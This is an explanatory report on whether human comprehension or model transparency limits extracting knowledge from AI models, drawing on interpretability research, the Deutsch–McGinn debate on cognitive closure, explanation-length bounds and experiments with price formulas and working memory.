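# Whether human comprehension or model transparency limits knowledge extraction from AI

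## What it means to extract knowledge from an AI model

Knowledge extraction is the attempt to get something an AI model has learned into a form that people can understand or use without the model. The need for it arises wherever a model does better than the experts. Suppose a diagnostic model reads scans more accurately than any specialist in the hospital. The hospital can simply act on the answers. But a doctor who receives only answers is no better a doctor afterward, and has little to go on when an answer looks odd. What would it take for the doctor to learn what the model knows? ("Knows" implies nothing here about a mind. It means that the model's calculations carry information that makes its answers good.)

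Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that an AI model's knowledge is often hard to extract and may be hard for people to understand or learn from. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins in MIT Technology Review. Krenn also thinks that tools, possibly AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

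### How a network stores what it has learned

Most current AI models are neural networks, which perform very long sequences of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number that stays fixed once training ends), adds up the results and passes on the total, often after a small adjustment such as replacing negative totals with zero. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the unit passes on 0.7. This output is called an activation, and it exists only while the network is processing one input. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. What the network has learned is stored in the weights and affects its outputs through the activations.

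The people who hold a model can read every weight and record every activation, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation," as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) puts it. Part of the difficulty is how many numbers there are. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that a printout of a model with 200 billion weights, in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco.

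Even a single printed page of weights would be baffling. Chris Olah, a leading researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), explained why in a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He compared the weights to a compiled program, meaning the raw instructions that a computer runs, and the activations to the program's memory. An instruction like y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight of −0.3 describes how one activation affects another, so it is uninformative until the reader knows what both activations represent.

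An engineer taking apart ordinary software can try to reconstruct the readable source code, with named variables, that somebody once wrote. A neural network has nothing like source code to recover, because training goes straight from an objective to the weights, as Olah pointed out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Studying only a model's behavior doesn't help much either. A model with just twenty yes-or-no inputs can receive 1,048,576 combinations, and each further input doubles the number. Nobody could test every possible input to a model that takes in text or images. The weights describe the model's behavior on all those inputs in a finite space, which is why Olah looks for understanding there. Researchers then split the activations into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. They call each piece a feature, meaning a direction or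 unit in the activations that a tool treats as representing one concept.

### Microscope AI

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a use Olah saw for this kind of understanding. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of many conversations. In his account, Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought that people worried about AI safety had accepted too easily that advanced AI must consist of agents, systems that act in the world. People could instead use machine learning as a microscope, by training a model to predict, keeping it from acting, and looking inside it to learn about the world.

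The example was Google Translate, which people can use for its translations for years without learning any grammar. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program, which a linguist might consult without translating a sentence. Olah had earlier compared looking at pictures of a network's insides to looking through a telescope, where the viewer learns a little about the telescope and a great deal about the stars.

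Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reduced microscope AI to two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data that people want to understand, and use transparency tools (methods for looking inside a model) to check that the model is not performing optimization, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal.
2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

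Hubinger saw problems with both the check and the extraction. A model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for this person in this situation?" probably has to run some kind of optimization, so the distinction the check relies on may be hard to draw even in theory. The success of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, suggested that training strong predictors would be affordable, but it was unclear how much extracting their knowledge would cost.

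But Hubinger's "biggest question mark" was whether better human understanding alone could do what people would otherwise want AI agents to do. Microscope AI will not control a robot's fingers. It is also useless when there are so many small decisions that paying people to make them would cost too much. It is more promising where a few decisions matter a lot, as in running a company or directing research, because the cost of paying a person to make them is small compared with what is at stake. According to Hubinger, Olah was more pessimistic. He thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and hoped mainly for other benefits of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before its release.

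Olah was optimistic that looking inside a network could work. A full translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but Olah still expected it to match the model and make sense to people. An operating system can run without any one person holding all of it in mind, but a doctor at a bedside has to hold knowledge in mind to use it, so how knowledge gets from the model to a person needs closer examination.

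### The five links between a model and its use

That path has five links, which are the model, a tool, an account, a reader and a use. Suppose a network uses the weather forecast and the calendar to predict how many loaves a shop will sell tomorrow, and it does so more accurately than the shop's baker, who has thirty years' experience. The model has learned that a wet morning reduces sales by 30 loaves on a school day, when parents would otherwise walk past the door, but has no effect in the holidays. The tool is a program that adds rain to the input or removes it and records how the prediction changes. The program prints a sheet of results, which is the account. An account is anything a tool or model gives a person as a description of what the model has learned or does, such as features, diagrams, examples, prose or code. The reader is the baker, who uses the knowledge by still baking the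 right number of loaves after the subscription to the forecasting service lapses. A baker who continues to rely on the service may run a better shop but has not extracted any knowledge from the model.

Extraction can fail at the model, which may predict well without containing the knowledge anyone hoped to find. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers probed their internals, they found that the models had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Even with perfect tools, a physicist could not find the law of gravitation in such a model. The bakery's network may similarly have learned a pattern caused by roadworks that kept customers away for two winters.

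Even if the model contains the pattern, the tool can miss it, for example by varying the weather but never the calendar. Or the tool may measure everything, but the account of its results may leave the pattern out. Suppose two-thirds of the days the shop opens are school days. A summary sheet that averages over the year will report that rain lowers the forecast by 20 loaves, a figure that is 10 too low in term time and 20 too high in the holidays. A sheet that lists the forecast for every combination of twenty conditions is exact, but the failure then occurs at the reader, because the sheet has more than a million lines and the baker gives up on the first page. Even a baker who understands the pattern may have no use for it, because the flour order goes in a week ahead, before anyone can tell which mornings will be wet.

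These failures look the same from the outside. In each case, the shop throws away as much bread as before, and nobody can tell from the leftovers which step failed. The debate over whether tools or people are the bottleneck is about which step usually fails. This matters because a better tool won't help a baker who needed a shorter sheet.

### Open, faithful, understood, verified

Words like "transparent" and "interpretable" blur four conditions, any of which can hold while others fail.

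A model is open to inspection when people can read its weights and activations. This is the easiest condition to meet. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, note that researchers have the exact computation by which a network turns input into output, "as much a program of its behavior as one could hope," and that nobody considers this enough for understanding. They compare this to the small worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the wiring of its entire nervous system, but the map has not been enough to understand how the worm works.

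An account is faithful when it matches what the model actually computes, to within a stated error. The baker's one-figure sheet is faithful to within 20 loaves, which is not much use when the whole effect is 30. Faithfulness is easy to mistake for plausibility, which is how convincing an account seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished the two using the example of a text generator that researchers train on human-written explanations and then attach to a model. The generator will produce the sort of sentences people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst outcome when legal consequences depend on it.

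Testing whether an explanation is faithful is harder than defining faithfulness. A test is useful only if an explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) illustrates this with an older finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers randomly scramble the model's weights, so those methods cannot be explaining anything about the model. Better tests exist, but they are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, that the results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating the proxies remains an open problem.

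A reader understands an account when they can apply what it conveys to new cases without going back to the model. One way to measure this is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output on an input they have not seen. Having a name for something falls well short of understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues make this point about new words for unfamiliar concepts, which can let people refer to a thing without knowing what it is.

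Verification means establishing that an extracted claim is true, which does not require understanding why. The baker can count loaves sold on wet mornings for a year and confirm that sales drop only when school is in session, without ever thinking of the parents. Verification also differs from checking faithfulness, because it compares the claim with the world rather than with the model. Posner and colleagues' main complaint about using interpretability for science is that it interprets the model rather than the world. If the bakery's network has learned an error from the roadworks, a perfectly faithful account of the network will repeat that error.

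*Glyph* (2026) extracts concepts from clinical data and uses an automated procedure to interpret those significantly associated with future disease. It counts a concept as interpretable if its interpretation passes a discrimination test with at least 75 percent accuracy. Of the concepts drawn from radiology reports, 88.6 percent passed, and 76.6 and 86.7 percent of the interpretations carried over to two outside sites. The high pass rate was expected because the reports already describe the findings in words. These figures are evidence that the interpretations fit the concepts, but they don't show whether a radiologist would learn anything from them or whether a concept associated with later disease reflects a cause of it.

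### Machine-only concepts

The baker already had the words "rain" and "school", but a model may also use concepts that have no word because no person has ever had them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents what humans know and what machines know as two overlapping sets, H and M. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to it. For example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to spot beaks on birds.

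The overlap between M and H contains what both the model and people know. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts reflected inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess without seeing any human games. The part of H outside M contains what only people know. The remaining region, M−H, contains machine-only concepts, which a model uses but no person yet has. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators. Anyone can replay the move, but in 2025 Hewitt and colleagues still counted the general idea behind it among those people had yet to understand.

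The borders of these sets are less firm than they look in a diagram. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron," a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because it probably differs from the human idea of sentiment in systematic ways that the familiar label hides. Olah ran into a related difficulty when trying to define a feature. If a feature has to be a property that people can put into words, the definition excludes in advance any that people do not understand.

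A model can beat human experts without using any concept they lack. Schut and colleagues list three things that could make a machine superhuman: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people lack. They count only the last two as superhuman knowledge. A program that wins by examining millions of positions a second may have nothing to teach a person who can't do the same. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how much of a model's advantage over experts can be taught. The direct way is to try teaching it, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess concepts and four grandmasters.

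## The two explanations for failure and how to tell them apart

There are two rival explanations when people fail to learn what a model knows. A transparency limit means that there is a faithful account short enough to use, but no available tool produces it. A comprehension limit means that even the shortest faithful account is more than the reader can absorb. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to work on, because better tools would overcome a transparency limit, but a comprehension limit would remain even if interpretability research succeeded completely.

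### The argument that people are the limit

The case for a comprehension limit has three premises:

1. The valuable knowledge in a superhuman model includes machine-only concepts.
2. Some of these concepts have no faithful account that a person could absorb.
3. Extracting knowledge requires a person to absorb it.

If all three are true, even perfect tools would leave some of the model's valuable knowledge out of human reach.

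The first premise does not hold for every superhuman model. If a program wins by raw computing power alone, extraction fails because there is nothing to extract, not because of a limit in the tools or the reader.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of the argument rests on counting the possible distinctions. Each way of sorting a network's possible internal states into two groups is one distinction, so a network with N possible states allows 2^N. Ten states allow 1,024 distinctions, and 300 states allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these would take impractically long to describe, but most are also arbitrary groupings that the network never uses. The count shows that many machine-only concepts are possible, and Pierucci and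 colleagues leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models have any.

Experiments so far have mostly found familiar concepts, such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. They argue that researchers have mostly looked for things they could already name. For example, one common method trains a small classifier to detect a concept in a model's activations, which requires someone to first label the training examples with that concept. This is a good reason not to conclude much from the lack of unfamiliar concepts in the results, but it isn't evidence that such concepts exist.

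Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and to a late step in a program that changes its result. "Expectation violation" would be a rough label, but the feature might represent something more exact. Researchers could find the feature, strengthen or suppress it, and measure the effects on the model's behavior, and still be unable to say what it represents.

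The best evidence for machine-only concepts comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero's play that seem to be missing from human games. But the grandmasters who studied these concepts appear to have learned them. People may still be able to learn a concept that nobody has yet, so the comprehension argument depends heavily on its claim that there are some concepts people can never learn.

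### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any concepts are permanently out of reach. In an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery." He had argued for this view in his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He was responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thought that believing this was no better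 than believing in the supernatural.

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the idea of an electron, even though electrons are real and not supernatural. McGinn saw no reason to think that human minds, which are also products of evolution, are open to every true theory. He proposed that they are closed to the theory that explains how the brain produces consciousness.

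The monkey example answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Deutsch thinks that humans made a jump to universality, becoming able to explain anything explicable, and a monkey's limits are weak evidence about a creature that has made that jump. McGinn thinks that minds differ in their powers and blind spots, and that human minds have blind spots too. Nobody has a test that would decide between the two views.

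Some readers of the forum post objected that Deutsch's remedy for limited memory doesn't produce understanding. One said that a person with enough paper and time could compute an enormous number by following rules and still have nothing to say about the result. Another said that a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why they work. The objection also applies to neural networks. Anyone who can multiply and add could, in principle, run a language model by hand, but they would learn nothing about language from doing so. With 7 billion weights and one multiplication per second, producing the first word would take about 220 years.

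Deutsch could answer that people use computers to find patterns as well as to do sums. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) makes a similar point about thinking aids in general. People can combine them in endless ways, so anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it. Probably nobody could meet that standard for any concept in any model. But the standard concerns what humanity might eventually achieve. A doctor with an afternoon to learn the patterns a diagnostic model uses could face a comprehension limit even if Deutsch is right.

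### Does a person have to absorb the knowledge?

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) replied to McGinn that having a true theory is different from having an intuitive grasp of it. Their example is quantum superposition, in which a particle can be at two locations at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry concluded that McGinn had shown, at most, that some true theories will never make intuitive sense to us.

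A doctor could use a strange rule from a diagnostic model in the same way. If a trial confirms that the rule predicts disease, the doctor can apply it without knowing why it works. This counts as extraction because the doctor no longer needs the model, although someone who understood the rule would be better at spotting patients it doesn't fit. But the rule has to be short, like Schrödinger's equation, which fits on one line. The doctor would need a computer to apply a rule with a million conditions, and so would be as dependent on a machine as before.

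An AI system might also read a long account on the doctor's behalf. If it shortens the account faithfully and the doctor absorbs the result, the system has been a better tool. If it only supplies answers, the doctor is just relying on a different model.

Strangeness alone is not much of an obstacle to extracting knowledge, since people can use knowledge they find strange. Size is a more serious obstacle.

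### Olah's curve

Olah thought strangeness would matter too, but only for very capable models. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reproduced a graph Olah liked to use, which plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are. The curve starts high because a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, is easy to read. It then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. It rises again as more capacity makes the concepts clearer. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012.

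Olah expected interpretability to keep rising until models reached roughly human level. Beyond that, he thought, their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien," and interpretability would fall again. The first dip occurs because the model's own concepts are muddled, so even a perfect tool couldn't find clear ones. The second would occur because people don't have the model's concepts, even though those concepts are clear.

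Hubinger suspected that the second fall was an artifact of assuming an unaided human reader. Interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off, for an "amplified" reader, meaning a person working with AI help. This reply is reasonable if the purpose is to check a model for dangerous behavior, because it may be enough for the person and the AI helpers to understand the model together. It is less reassuring if the purpose is to teach people, because the knowledge could reach the helpers but not the person.

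The curve is also mostly conjecture. The evidence Hubinger reported for the middle stretch was a comparison of image networks, and the final fall was a 2019 prediction about models that did not yet exist. Olah's confidence that interpretability could work at all depended on how quickly the work of interpreting models would increase as they grew, which nobody knew.

### The argument that tools are the limit

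No tool has ever given a complete and faithful account of a strong model, and when people have received good material, as the grandmasters did, they have learned from it. The failures so far therefore seem to come from the tools, which supports the view that transparency is the limit.

Existing explanation methods leave a lot out, and Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that these methods do not aim to be complete. Some report how much each part of an input contributed to one answer. Others describe part of the model's behavior in text, or approximate the model with a simpler one that performs worse.

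Even toy networks have been hard to explain fully. A common test case is clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2023, researchers who had trained small networks to do such sums worked out what went into the networks' middle layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. One team described the layer's behavior by listing its output for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) counted such a list as "zero understanding" of how the layer works. Using a clock with 59 hours, the paper found that the layer estimates the area under a curve. Each of the layer's 512 units contributes roughly one thin rectangle, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area. The pattern held in another 150 networks.

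So a short account existed, but earlier methods had missed it. The obstacle was a transparency limit, which has since been overcome, and much larger networks probably contain similar cases.

Successful teaching is weaker evidence, because researchers often choose what to teach. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that failed this filter. The grandmasters' success shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not that they could have learned the rest. The tools are also biased toward concepts that people can already name, which similarly keeps the hardest material away from readers.

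Another problem with blaming the tools for never having produced a complete account is that no tool could have produced a usable one if every complete account of a strong model is enormous.

### Faithfulness at the price of length

A model's weights and the code that runs them are a complete and perfectly faithful account of the model, but they are far too long for anyone to use. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading English nonstop at 238 words a minute would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, contains 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. Reading it at that rate would take 14 years. Remembering it is even less realistic, because the record for memorizing digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

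Could someone compress the weights into something readable without losing anything? Suzuki and Wang proved that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, a completely faithful explanation and a short one. Their proof relates three quantities, which can all be measured in bits:

- The complexity of the environment is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from a given input. Mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity.
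- The model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the right output. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave it 1 in 1,024.
- The explanation's length counts only if a fixed program could use the explanation to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone liked.

Leaving aside a constant and some small logarithmic terms, they showed that on average

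loss + length of explanation ≥ complexity.

Someone who has a faithful explanation can use it to calculate the probability the model assigns to each output. They then need only a few extra bits to identify the right output, and the number of extra bits is the loss. The explanation and the extra bits together amount to a program that produces the right output, so their combined length can't be less than the output's complexity, which is the length of the shortest such program. If right outputs have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's loss is 100 bits, the explanation must be at least about 900 bits long, and it may be much longer.

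We can infer little about the explanation from the inequality when the loss is almost as large as the complexity, for example when outputs are mostly random and the model can't predict them either. Suzuki and Wang reply that this is not generally the case. They also acknowledge that it is practically impossible to calculate the complexity of a real environment, such as human conversation. They believe it is high partly because no short program has ever written good text.

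*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) reaches the related result, without considering the environment, that any explanation simpler than the shortest full description of a model must contain some error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured something close to the size of this error on networks small enough to check completely. They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then wrote proofs that guaranteed a minimum accuracy. The length of a proof was roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

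| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million possible inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9 percent |
| Split the network into three parts and check each | about 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Also use an explanation of how the parts work | about 2 million | 70.2 percent |

The networks were equally accurate throughout. The guaranteed accuracy fell because a short proof has to use the worst case for whatever its explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues also found signs that guaranteed accuracy fell less with shorter proofs when the explanations were more faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore judges an explanation by whether it gives a better guarantee for the same proof length, or the same guarantee with a shorter proof. These proofs were for computers to check, so they are only a rough guide to what a person could follow.

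This trade-off between faithfulness and brevity makes the two limits hard to separate. A developer can respond to critics who call an explanation unfaithful by adding detail until readers give up, or to readers who find it too long by cutting it until it is wrong. The reader seems to be the problem in the first case and the tool in the second, but the model and the tool may be the same in both.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining only what matters for a particular use. This loses little in knowledge extraction, since a heart specialist who wants to know what a language model has learned about heart disease doesn't need to know how it writes poetry. The relevant measure is therefore the length of the shortest faithful account of the knowledge the reader wants.

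### A test using three lengths

The following test is this report's own and not an established method. It applies to one reader and one piece of knowledge, and it requires a decision in advance about how much error is acceptable. It then compares three lengths:

- **L\*** is the length of the shortest faithful account that would work for this reader, including any background the reader would need.
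- **L** is the length of the faithful account that the tool actually gives.
- **B** is the longest account that the reader can absorb.

If L ≤ B, extraction works. If L\* ≤ B < L, the tool limits extraction, because a short enough account exists and the tool has not provided it. If B < L\*, comprehension limits extraction, and no tool can help this reader unless B increases.

Suppose a model perfectly adds hours on a 113-hour clock, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 90 plus 40 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. One tool prints every sum in a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 lines. Another prints a single line: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Both accounts are perfectly faithful to the model, but a reader who knows how to subtract and can learn only 100 lines could learn the rule and not the full table.

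Suppose a second model has memorized a table of the same size, but with each answer picked at random. Almost no such table has a description much shorter than the table itself.

| What the tool prints | L\* | L | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one-line rule | 1 | 1 | 100 | Extraction works |
| The full table of sums | 1 | 12,769 | 100 | The tool is the limit |
| The table of answers from a hat | about 12,769 | 12,769 | 100 | Comprehension is the limit |

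Readers of either table face 12,769 lines and give up, although only the table of sums, not the one drawn from a hat, could have been replaced by a single line.

The acceptable error has to be fixed in advance because a tool can always shorten an account by making it wrong. "Just add the two numbers" is shorter than the correct rule, but it gives the wrong answer for 6,328 of the 12,769 sums. The piece of knowledge has to be fixed too. The one-line rule is all a person needs to do the sums, but it doesn't explain how a network does them. Yip and colleagues wanted that explanation, which is longer and involves waves and areas under curves.

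B varies widely between readers. The answers in the table from the hat have at most 38,307 digits in total, so the person who memorized 70,000 digits of pi might be able to learn the table. L\* also varies, since a child who had never learned to subtract would need a lesson before they could use the one-line rule. In these terms, McGinn holds that L\* may be infinite for every human reader, while Deutsch holds that it is always finite. Even if Deutsch is right, L\* can be far larger than B.

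### What success and failure can prove

People can measure L and estimate B, but no general method can compute L\*. To be certain that an account is the shortest, someone would have to rule out every shorter one. A shorter account might be a program, and some programs run for a very long time before they produce anything. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can always distinguish these from programs that run forever.

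The length of any faithful account that somebody has already found is an upper bound on L\*, but not a lower bound. If a reader absorbs that account and uses it correctly on new cases, then L\* ≤ B for that reader. The new cases are essential because a feeling of understanding proves very little. Vlerick and Boudry note that people once found Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy easy to understand.

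If the reader fails, however, we can be certain only that this account didn't work. Someone may later find a shorter one, as happened with the middle layer of the clock-arithmetic networks. McGinn accepted the same point about consciousness, writing that "longstanding historical failure is suggestive, but scarcely conclusive."

This gives defenders of the transparency argument an unearned advantage, because after any failure they can say that a better tool would have worked, and nobody can prove them wrong. But failures still count as evidence, and researchers can make them more informative by changing one thing at a time. They can give similar readers a shorter but equally faithful account, and if those readers do better, the original tool was at least part of the problem. They can also keep the account the same and give readers more time or training, which raises B. The clearest evidence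 for a comprehension limit would come from readers failing to understand a model whose own formula is about as short as any faithful account could be, because a better tool could shorten almost nothing.

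## People shown a fully open price model: experiments on cognitive load

A simple formula for the price of an apartment is about as open as a model can be, because the formula is the whole model and fits on one screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested how well people could use such a formula.

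The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway, and they had a model to help them. For some, the model used only two of the facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants got a price formula that used two of the apartment's features, and others got one that used all eight. About half of each group saw the formula and the rest saw only its predictions, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. The two formulas were almost equally accurate and gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for the ordinary apartments in the test, so differences in how people behaved had to come mainly from what they saw on the screen.

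In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict (a forward simulation test). They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-term formula guessed the model's output most accurately. Those who saw the eight-term formula were the least accurate, behind even people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 new people.

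People could use the two-term formula, which described the eight-term model's predictions for ordinary apartments just as well to the nearest $100,000. Their failure to use the eight-term formula looks like a comprehension limit, since that formula was completely faithful, but by the test of three lengths it was too long, and the shortest adequate account was within their reach.

In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the two-term formula on earlier apartments made first estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot. If so, this was a small case of knowledge extraction.

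### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-term formula strayed as far from the model's predictions as people whose eight-input model was hidden. On average, people's estimates would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The last two apartments in the test were unusual and chosen to make the model fail. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000. The formula shows why this is too high, but people who saw a formula, long or short, corrected the prediction less than people who saw none.

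A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-term model priced it at $1,190,000. People who weren't shown a model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people who were.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. One was information overload, in which the numbers in the formula take attention away from the unusual apartment. The other was anchoring, the tendency to make estimates close to a number already in view. People made their final estimates with their own guess at the model's output still on the screen. Those who had seen the two-term formula had guessed that output accurately, so their anchor was too high.

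Two further experiments changed the procedure to find out more.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing a formula make people correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one-tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's output | Yes |
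| 4, with a warning | 403 | As above, plus a message that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual | No |

In the fourth experiment, people could not anchor on their own guesses, but showing them the formula still did harm, so that kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning then removed the harm, even though the formula stayed the same.

"Overload" may be too strong a word. The fourth experiment used only the two-term formula, which contains three numbers, and nobody measured how much participants were holding in mind. The warning would have worked equally well if the formula had drawn people's attention to the bathrooms and floor area and away from the bedrooms, which it ignores. Either way, people knew enough to spot the mistake but were paying attention to something else.

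### How much a person can hold in mind

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. In the 1950s, the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory can hold about seven items. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories* recounts that the psychologist Nelson Cowan later arrived at a lower figure of about four, give or take one, when people can't group the items or get help from long-term memory.

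Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, one camp thinks working memory has a fixed number of slots, and anything beyond about four items gets lost. The other thinks people can hold any number of items, but remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

A third proposal fits formulas especially well. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to the links between things more than to the things themselves. He gave people lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one that hadn't been on it, so they remembered the words but not which went where. Someone reading a price formula has the same problem, because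 they can't use $350,000 and $1,000 without remembering which belongs to bathrooms and which to square feet, and the eight-term formula has eight such pairs.

People get around the limit by chunking, which means learning to treat a group of items as one. The classic evidence comes from William Chase and Herbert Simon, who found that after a glance at a position from a real game, chess masters remembered far more of it than novices did. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* describes their theory that masters have no more room in memory than anyone else, but each of their chunks is a familiar pattern of several pieces. The masters' large advantage did not carry over to boards with shuffled pieces. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from many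 fields and found that experts keep some advantage on random material. Chunking predicts this, because a few small patterns still occur by chance in random material.

Chunks also help people think. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* explains that some chunks are tied to useful information, such as which moves tend to be good in that kind of position. A master who recognizes such a pattern therefore also recalls moves to consider.

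These results predict fairly clearly that people will struggle to understand accounts with hundreds of parts. Some tools for studying language models produce a diagram in which each node stands for a feature and each line for one feature's influence on another. Even after researchers prune such a diagram, many nodes still need labels, according to *Circuit-Diff* (2026). A diagram with 300 nodes has 44,850 pairs of nodes that a line could connect, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. If Oberauer is right, the lines will cause readers more trouble than the nodes.

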